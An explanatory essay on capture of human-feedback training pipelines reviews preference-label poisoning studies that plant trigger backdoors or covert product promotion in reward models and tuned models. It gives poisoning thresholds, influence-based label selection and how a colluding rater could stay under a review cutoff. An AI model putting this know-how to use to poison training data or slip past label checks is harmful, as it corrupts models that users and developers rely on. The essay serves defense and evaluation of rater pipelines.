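# Rater independence as a defense against capture of human feedback pipelines

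## How do people's ratings become a reward model, and what would it mean to capture them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes an AI model using people's judgments of its answers. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Its developer then pays raters (also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers) to compare the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score answers as they would, and the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

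The raters' judgment thus ends up in a product, most of whose users will never learn who the raters were. Someone who controlled enough of the ratings could substitute their own judgment. One possible defense is to keep raters separate by country, employer and social ties. How much this can protect against capture depends on what happens to a rating after the rater submits it.

### One comparison, from prompt to tuned model

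*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail the feedback pipeline for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A contractor saw a prompt with four to nine answers and ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 preference labels. The labels from one ranking were far from independent evidence. When the team shuffled all the labels into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so the team treated each ranking as one unit instead.

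Anthropic used a simpler task. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task chose the better response, while those on the "red-teaming" task, who were trying to provoke bad behavior, chose the more harmful one. The developer's instructions therefore determine whether a choice counts for or against a response.

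Either way, the record that enters training is a prompt, a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B. To turn such records into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality r, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

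where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. The reward model is a neural network that estimates r, and training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. Because the difference is 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the rater chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses B. The resulting correction is proportional to the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore produces a correction almost three times as large here as one that agrees. This helps the model learn from its mistakes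 when the label is honest, but it also gives an attacker more influence when the label is false.

The same arithmetic applies to many labels. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is log(73/27), again about 1. Switching 20 of those 73 votes to B shrinks the difference to log(53/47), or about 0.12, and switching 24 puts B ahead. A real reward model also generalizes from other prompts, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how much poisoned data an attack needs.

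In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the raters' choices governed answers that no rater had seen. Bai and colleagues repeated the whole process, updating both models about once a week with new feedback on the latest version.

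Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward r, the best model under the closeness penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Turned around, the formula gives the reward in terms of the tuned model π:

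r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model itself:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)]).

Training on this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The reward is implicit in the ratio between the probabilities that the tuned model and the starting model assign to an answer. DPO needs the same preference labels, so removing the separate reward model does little to change the risk of capture. False labels now train the language model directly instead of first training a reward model.

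### Where human labels enter training in 2026

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources of reward that developers now use alongside preference labels. In mathematics and programming, software can check an answer against a known solution without a rater. For open-ended tasks, developers use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge applies the criteria one by one and combines the results into a score.

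The laboratories' own documents still list human preferences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In an earlier card, from May 2025, Anthropic named human feedback alongside Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI judges answers against written principles. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data. It is unclear how much of the training signal comes from people. Anthropic's card gives no count of labels, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* marks Google's methods of acquiring data "Not disclosed". Not every rating is used to train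 a model, either. In a statement that Android Authority reprinted in December 2024, Google said that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work.

Some automated judges also depend on human labels. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labeled pair of answers and checks whether each rubric supports the original preference, so a false label would presumably select a false rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) likewise trains a rubric writer on human preferences and uses its rubrics to reward research agents. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score each answer instead of people, and the median score on each criterion trains the judge.

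In other cases, people write the criteria themselves, and some are well paid. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) followed a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who took work with the San Francisco company Mercor. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Her managers referred to the AI developer only as "the client". In her next assignment, which was closer to classic rating, she scored chatbot conversations with real users against set criteria.

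The shift toward rubrics probably means fewer human judgments, each with more influence. A preference label compares one pair of answers, while a rubric can affect the score of every answer the judge grades with it. An attacker who has lost access to ten thousand labels may gain more by influencing one person who writes rubrics.

### What counts as capture

Capture means gaining enough control over the ratings to steer the trained model toward one's own ends. A bored rater who clicks at random damages the data but doesn't capture it, because random clicks don't steer the model toward any particular goal. Capture can also be narrow, as with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* by reversing preference labels only where the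 prompt contained a particular phrase.

Someone always influences the ratings, so a definition of capture needs a baseline. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three possible roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment, supply independent evidence about what is right or true, or hold some authority of their own over how the model behaves. InstructGPT fits the first role, since OpenAI screened applicants partly by their agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75%. In that role, the screening is quality control, and capture is whatever moves the labels away from the designers' judgment. If raters are instead supposed to speak for the public, the screening itself starts to look like a mild form of capture.

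### Five attackers

A single dishonest rater controls only their own labels, but in a small pool that is already a considerable share. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Split evenly among 40 contractors, that is 825 each, or 2.5% of the data. Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor because of cost, so no one else could outvote a false label. Researchers still treat single labels as normal practice. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, takes a dataset with four labels per comparison and samples one "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

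A colluding group has the combined share of its members. When several raters judge the same comparison, the group can also control the majority vote, which a lone rater cannot do. For example, two colluders on a panel of three decide the result.

One person with many accounts, known as Sybil accounts, can do everything a colluding group can without recruiting others or trusting them to keep quiet. The accounts look like a healthy variety of people to the project's managers.

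A vendor, the company that recruits and manages raters for AI developers, has a different kind of power because it decides which raters to accept and whose work passes review, and often relays the developer's instructions to them. It could therefore shape what raters deliver even if they were all honest and didn't know one another. One vendor may also serve competing developers. Mercor's main clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and developers of foundation models supplied about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company is also seeking Chinese developers as clients.

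The developer, the last of the five, has the least need to tamper with labels because it writes the instructions, picks the prompts and chooses which data to keep. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Raters don't control these choices, so arrangements among them do little to limit the developer's power.

Several of these attackers can each corrupt a different stage of training. Sanderson and colleagues tested this and found that some combinations of attacks worked even though each attack had looked negligible by itself.

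### Independent in what sense?

Raters are geographically independent if they live and work in different places, so no single government, local labor market or regional event affects all of them. They are organizationally independent if they answer to different employers, vendors or platforms, so no one manager can instruct or dismiss them all. They are socially independent if they do not know, talk to or otherwise influence one another.

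A project can have one kind of separation between raters without the others. InstructGPT's raters lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia and came through two hiring channels, which gave them some geographic and a little organizational separation. But they all worked for one client, followed the same instructions, and took their questions to a shared chat room where the researchers answered.

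All three kinds of separation serve two goals that are easy to confuse. The first goal is that raters' errors should be unrelated, so that one rater getting a comparison wrong doesn't change the chance that the next one will. The usual measure is the error correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. The second goal is to avoid common control, so that no person or organization can decide what several raters will answer.

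Raters who have no connection to each other can still make the same mistakes. Two strangers on different continents, with different employers, may both favor an answer because it is longer and more confident. Instructions can also lead raters to share a bias, even when nobody intends harm. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility about what one knows, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions.

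The opposite failure is harder to see. Suppose two raters judge the same 1,000 comparisons. On 980 of them, both work honestly, and each errs a quarter of the time, independently of the other. The remaining 20 concern one company's product, and on those both raters give the false answer ordered by the same paymaster. Their error correlation over the whole batch is about 0.06, which most project managers would welcome, even though the paymaster completely controls both raters' answers on the only topic it cares about.

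High agreement among raters is just as ambiguous. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The raters evidently had similar preferences, but they had all worked under the same researchers and instructions, so the similarity could reflect their own views or what they had been told to think. Labels alone rarely settle which it is. Finding out who controls the raters takes other evidence, such as who pays them, who can reject their work, and whether each account belongs to a different person.

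## How much of the data must an attacker control, and how many raters is that?

An attack's poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted. In experiments on preference labels, attacks have worked at rates from 0.3% to 50%. The rate needed depends mostly on what the attacker wants from the model and how freely the attacker can choose which comparisons to corrupt. Converting a rate into a number of raters also requires knowing roughly how evenly they shared the work. In the early datasets, a few raters did most of it.

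### A hidden trigger in Anthropic's data

Later researchers still use the experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) as a benchmark. The attacker is a rater on Anthropic's harmlessness task who writes requests for harmful help, adds a secret trigger word, and labels the more harmful answer as the safer one. The aim is a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with harmful requests on any topic when the trigger appears, but refuse them as usual otherwise.

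Hiring raters to collect new data would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr altered the dataset that Bai and colleagues had made public. They took its 42,537 harmlessness comparisons and, in a random subset, added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained reward models based on Meta's LLaMA-2 language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B) and tested them on about 2,200 other comparisons, once with the trigger and once without. Accuracy in the table below is the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

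| Poisoning rate | Corrupted comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 1,701 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 2,126 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

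With 0.5% of the data corrupted (212 examples), the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts fell from 73.3% to 42.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing every judgment would have lowered it to about 27%, so the attack took the model two-thirds of the way to a complete reversal. At 5%, the reversal was nearly complete. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed intact, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would not have noticed the attack. The larger model was about as vulnerable. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, also worked. Corrupting the most harmful conversations instead of random ones gave the attacker no consistent advantage.

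When Rando and Tramèr used their poisoned reward models to tune language models with PPO, the backdoor carried over to the models users would talk to only when 5% of the data was poisoned, ten times the rate that had worked on the reward model. This held for both model sizes. They tested the tuned models on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough when they ran PPO over the prompts twice, or when they poisoned only conversations about murder, though the murder backdoor carried over poorly to other topics.

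### Why the tuned model is harder to reach

A rater's label trains the reward model directly but affects the language model only through PPO. During PPO, the poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer to a triggered prompt only if the language model produces one, which it seldom does after training on safe answers. Triggered prompts are also rare at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with only one PPO prompt in 200 containing the trigger. At 5%, one in 20 does, and the reward model also prefers the harmful answer by a wider margin, which gives the language model a stronger training signal. Rando and Tramèr also suggested that RLHF may tolerate bad labels because it already has to work with labels from honest raters who often disagree.

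An experiment closer to covert advertising supports the first explanation. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons, without a trigger, in which the preferred answer praised or criticized one of six targets, among them Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees. The added comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. On average, the resulting reward models scored the planted answers above the ones people had favored in 80 to 95% of cases. The team then had the language model write 32 answers to each prompt and trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest, instead of using PPO. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had steered the model. In 10 of the 12 attacks meant to make the model praise a target, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers did so.

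The planted answers had also entered an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Whenever the model already mentioned the target in the intended tone more than 5.3% of the time before any reward training, the attack succeeded. When the team had a clean reward model rank the poisoned model's answers, the reward model rarely chose planted answers until they made up the majority. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommended taking the data for the two stages from different sources.

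Sanderson and colleagues found an even stronger dependence. When they poisoned only the reward model's data, the PPO-tuned model's rate of harmful compliance stayed near zero, even with 5% of that data poisoned. When they also corrupted 2% of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning, the attack worked on all but the smallest model they tried. Rando and Tramèr, who reported the 5% threshold in 2023, had also included their poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning, for simplicity, but wrote that the attack works without that step. The newer result is a reason to doubt that poisoning 5% of the preference labels is always enough on its own, though the two teams used different models and measured harm differently.

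Sanderson and colleagues needed much less poisoned data to attack DPO, which has no reward model. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning preference labels alone succeeded 92.8% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1.5% and 100% of the time at 2%. A rate of 1% was enough if they had also corrupted 0.5% of the refusal examples. There were only 4,500 refusal examples, so about 22 bad demonstrations replaced some 425 bad comparisons. A project that hires the same people to write demonstrations and compare answers is open to this combined attack.

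Even under DPO, a model can learn a false preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models were trained with 10% poisoned pairs. One went from favoring the planted answer in 6.5% of cases to 98.7%, and the other from 1.3% to 99.6%, but the planted behavior carried over only partly to their responses to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO compares the two answers in a pair with each other, so one answer can become a hundred times more likely than the other while the model still almost never writes it.

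Rando and Tramèr's thresholds also depend on conditions that a developer could change. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the PPO stage reuses the prompts from the reward model's data, that nobody checks the labels, and that the rater who writes a prompt also ranks the answers. All of this was true of the pipeline Bai and colleagues described. If the developer uses different prompts for PPO, the prompts containing the attacker's trigger never reach that stage.

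Separating the prompt writer from the ranker, which Rando and Tramèr mention in a footnote, would help for a different reason. If a colluding group does the same share s of the writing and the ranking, and the project pairs writers with rankers at random, the group controls both sides of only s² of the comparisons. To control 5%, it would have to do 22% of the work, because 0.22² is about 0.05. Honest rankers would correctly label the group's remaining triggered prompts, which would make up about 17% of the data, more than three times the poisoned share. Those labels would train the reward model to ignore the trigger.

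### What an attacker can do by flipping labels

Many raters never write prompts and only choose between the answers they are given. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) limited their attacker to this role. The attacker's goal was to make the model give longer answers, which safety tests would miss and which cost users more where developers charge by length. In a dataset of 330,000 comparisons, the team flipped 5% of the labels, always in pairs where the rater had preferred the shorter answer. When they picked these pairs at random, the tuned model gave a longer answer than a clean model did to 57.1% of test prompts. When they instead picked the pairs to favor length as strongly as possible while disturbing the safety judgments as little as possible, the figure rose to 73.1%, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or pieces of words).

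The same method could plant a backdoor. Wang and colleagues used questions beginning with "How" as the trigger, and the poisoned model wrote longer answers to 70.2% of them, compared with 54.4% of other prompts. Honest people already write such questions, so separating prompt writers from rankers offers little protection against this kind of trigger.

Careful selection helps the attacker even more under DPO. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr in the same Anthropic data. When they chose comparisons at random, they needed to corrupt 4 to 5% of them, much as in the PPO experiments. They then used a model trained on the clean data to find the comparisons with the most influence on training, and corrupted those first. Corrupting about 0.5% of the data this way had a similar effect.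 After one model had trained for five passes over data corrupted at that rate, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 on average with selected examples and 2.26 with random ones. The selection didn't transfer well between models, however, since the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models tested.

The lowest threshold comes from *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The attacker wants to move particular answers up or down in the reward model's ranking. In the safety experiment, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly every time, without a trigger. Some of the attacks flip the comparisons that most resemble the answers the attacker wants to promote. Defenses designed for other kinds of poisoning barely weakened the safety attack. The attackers Wu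 and colleagues had in mind included fake accounts and paid-off raters.

However, an ordinary rater can't pick the best 0.3 or 0.5% of a dataset, because raters see only the comparisons they are assigned. If the 212 most influential comparisons in Anthropic's data are spread at random, someone who does 4% of the work can expect to see eight or nine of them. The lowest thresholds are therefore more relevant to a vendor or an insider with access to the whole dataset. For a rater, or a few raters working together, the results for randomly chosen examples are the better guide.

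Broad changes to a model's behavior require corrupting much more of the data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without adding a trigger, to make the model more harmful to everyone, they had to corrupt 25% of the data with selected examples to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random. In such an attack, the false labels conflict with true ones about the same kind of request, and at 50% the two cancel out. Best-of-Venom also used no trigger, but its labels conflicted with far fewer honest ones, since few honest raters had expressed any view about mentioning Coca-Cola.

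### Does the share matter, or the number?

All of these thresholds are percentages, which suggests that a developer can dilute an attacker's influence by hiring more honest raters. But if the damage depends on the absolute number of false labels, hiring won't help, because a few hundred would do the same damage in a dataset of a million comparisons as in one of 40,000.

The best evidence for the absolute number comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in all of them, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The attack failed with 100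 documents. In supervised fine-tuning, they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their percentage. They did not test preference data.

Two years earlier, Rando had come to the opposite view about preference data. In the experiment with Tramèr, two PPO passes at a 3% poisoning rate showed the model more poisoned prompts in total than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. They took this as a sign that the rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. The evidence is thin, because the two passes repeated the same 1,276 poisoned prompts, while the single pass contained 2,126 different ones. The backdoor's strength could instead depend on the number of different poisoned prompts, which would produce the same result.

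Theory has not settled it either. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset so that training ends at a target model of the attacker's choice. Using simplified models, they proved that a number proportional to the size of the existing dataset is enough. This is an upper limit, and the attacker may get away with fewer. For DPO they also proved a lower limit. Leaving out some rounding, it is

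added comparisons ≥ (λ/ξ) · (d − √ε)² − n,

where n is the number of existing comparisons, d is the distance between the target model's parameters and the starting model's, and ε is the error that the attacker will accept. λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and ξ is a constant of about 0.28. Take λ = 1, d = 10 and a negligible ε. With no existing data, the attacker must write about 360 comparisons. With 100 existing comparisons the minimum is 260, and with 1,000 it is below zero and rules out nothing. The lower limit thus becomes empty for large datasets, and the question of whether honest data makes the attacker's job harder stays open.

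For flipped labels there is a more useful result. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified version of DPO in which a model's preference between two answers depends on a weighted sum of their features. In this setting, flipping a label shifts the total correction that training applies to the model by a fixed amount, never larger than 2β, where β is DPO's penalty strength. If g is the total pull of the clean dataset away from the target model, the attacker has to cancel it, so

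number of flips ≥ (size of g − tolerated error) / 2β.

The same three authors, Yang, Xu and Lai, later used this fixed shift for defense in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by removing or giving less weight to the comparisons whose reversal could have the largest effect.

The formula suggests that both sides of the dispute may be right about different attacks. The pull g is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the honest comparisons that contradict the attacker roughly doubles both g and the minimum number of flips. Honest comparisons about something else add little or nothing. If 100 raters split 73% to 27%, an attacker must flip 24 votes to reverse the majority. With 1,000 raters split the same way, the attacker must flip 231, which is about the same share. But for a backdoor, there may be hardly any votes to overturn, however large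 the dataset, because no honest rater has judged a prompt that contains the attacker's secret word.

The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues fit this reading. They increased the clean data a hundredfold, but the added data consisted of ordinary, harmless instructions. The examples that work against the backdoor, harmful requests with a proper refusal, always equaled the poisoned examples in number. Harmlessness comparisons are different because each new honest label also trains the model to refuse, and the model might then refuse triggered prompts too. The direct test would keep 212 poisoned comparisons fixed and add more and more clean ones. Rando and Tramèr, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues all used Anthropic's harmlessness data, but none of their main comparisons varied the amount of clean data in this way. For now, the safer assumption is that more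 honest raters dilute attempts to change a model's general behavior but may give little protection against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### From percentages to people

The number of raters that a poisoning rate represents depends first on how many people judge each comparison. Rando and Tramèr confirm that in the Anthropic data, a single rater both wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons also had only one rater. By contrast, labels in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, one of the two that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, reflect the accumulated votes of Reddit users. When one person judges each comparison, a rater's share of the comparisons is also the highest poisoning rate that rater can reach alone, but the calculation would be different for larger panels.

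A single rater could supply a large share of the data. For WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, the top five contractors supplied about half of the data, an average of about 10% each. About 20 workers supplied 80% of Anthropic's 2022 data, an average of about 4% each. For InstructGPT, an even split would have been 2.5% each. In each group, at least one person must have supplied at least the average share.

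The table shows how many such average contributors an attacker would need if each corrupted all of their work. The thresholds come from experiments on Anthropic's harmlessness data with randomly chosen examples, so they are only a rough guide for the other two projects.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | InstructGPT (2.5% each) | Anthropic (4% each) | WebGPT (10% each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the reward model only | 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
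| Backdoor in a DPO-tuned model | 2% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor on one topic in a PPO-tuned model | 3% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor on any topic in a PPO-tuned model | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| General harmfulness without a trigger, DPO | 50% | 20 | 13 | 5 |

One of Anthropic's prolific raters could have planted a backdoor in the reward model with an eighth of their labels. A backdoor in the tuned model would have taken three-quarters of their labels if it worked on one topic, and a second rater's help if it worked on any topic. In a project like WebGPT, half of one top contributor's labels would have been enough for any of these backdoors. Backdoors would therefore have taken only one or two raters, while a general change in the model's behavior would have taken most of the prolific raters at Anthropic and all five top contributors at WebGPT.

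The table assumes that nobody checks the raters' work, and even a crude check raises the number of raters a backdoor requires. Suppose the developer reviews each rater with a clean 7B reward model, which agrees with about 73% of the labels in Anthropic's data. A rater who flips an eighth of their labels lowers their agreement from 73% to about 67%, which could easily pass for carelessness or unusual taste, while flipping three-quarters lowers it to about 38%, which stands out. If the developer investigates everyone below 65%, a rater can safely flip only about 17% of their labels. If each rater does 4% of the work, a backdoor on one topic then takes five colluding raters instead of one, and a backdoor on any topic takes eight instead of two, although one rater is still enough to corrupt the reward model.

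Attacks that a single rater can carry out alone don't depend on whether the raters know one another or share an employer. Limiting each person's share of the work and checking their labels would do more against these attacks than keeping raters independent. Independence begins to matter when the attacker needs several raters, because someone then has to recruit them or create their accounts. The exception is a developer who also trains on feedback from the public, as in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), where an attacker doesn't have to be hired.

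All three concentration figures are from 2021 and 2022, and no developer appears to have published comparable ones for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Today's pools are probably larger, judging by Mercor's, but headcount alone is a poor guide to how many raters an attacker needs. If 400 raters shared the work equally, each would do 0.25%, and an attacker would need 20 of them to poison 5% of the data. If 20 of the 400 did 80% of the work, as at Anthropic in 2022, two of those 20 would be enough. Any developer or vendor that pays raters by the task already has the records to work out which case is closer to its own.

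## Why should independent raters help, and what does correlation cost?

Giving each comparison to several raters costs more money, but it lets honest raters outvote a false label. How much this improves accuracy depends on whether the added raters make the same mistakes as the first.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The standard argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on two options, one of which is correct. Each member chooses correctly with the same probability p, which is above ½, and the members' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

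For n raters, that probability is the sum over every outcome in which more than half of them are right:

P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. Take three raters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 · 0.7² · 0.3, or 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With five raters the figure is 84%, and with nine it is 90%. The returns diminish, but nine mediocre raters make a fairly good panel.

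If p is below ½, the theorem implies that adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. Nine raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that some judgments of taste may not have one. For preference labels, the "correct" choice is usually the one the developer's instructions call for. When both answers satisfy the instructions and raters differ only in taste, a majority vote measures popularity, and Condorcet's argument doesn't apply.

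### Unrelated errors, not unrelated votes

Independent raters still tend to agree, because they are all trying to find the same answer. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of comparisons, with both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. Independence requires only that their errors be unrelated once the correct answer is known. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives the example of two voters who are never wrong, so their votes always match but their errors have zero covariance.

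Independent raters will also disagree often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a panel of independent advisers splits with at least two votes on each side. By their formula, nine advisers who are each right 70% of the time split this way on 80% of questions and are unanimous on only 4%. A manager who sees this much disagreement may wrongly suspect bad work.

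Too little disagreement among raters can be a sign that their errors are related. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit", and they count it as evidence of related errors only after allowing for easy questions and differences in raters' skill.

### The effective number of raters

The cost of related errors follows from a short calculation. Let each rater's error on a comparison be 1 if the rater is wrong and 0 if the rater is right. If every rater has error rate q, each error has variance q(1 − q). If every pair of raters has error correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρq(1 − q). The share of the panel that is wrong is the average of n such errors. Its variance combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

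variance = [q(1 − q)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For a panel of m fully independent raters, the variance would be q(1 − q)/m. The two panels carry equally precise information when these variances are equal, which happens when

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This m is the effective number of raters. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At ρ = 0.39, nine raters are equivalent to 9/4.12, or about 2.2, independent raters. Adding 91 more raises this to only 100/39.61, or about 2.5, a gain of about a third of one independent rater.

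| Error correlation ρ | 3 raters | 9 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 8.3 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

For a panel of nine raters with a correlation of ρ = 0.39, cutting the correlation to 0.2 would help more than adding any number of equally correlated raters. A correlation of 0.01 hardly matters on a panel of nine, but it halves the value of a panel of a hundred.

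### Measurements on panels of AI judges

Researchers have measured ρ directly on panels of AI judges, which are language models used as raters. Models can cheaply answer the same thousand questions, and the researchers then compare their errors. These results are for models, which may have more in common with one another than human raters do, including training data.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer.

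The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02% under independence.

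Shared difficulty explains little of the 0.391 correlation between judges' errors, if difficulty is measured by how much people disagreed on a pair. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation dropped to 0.06.

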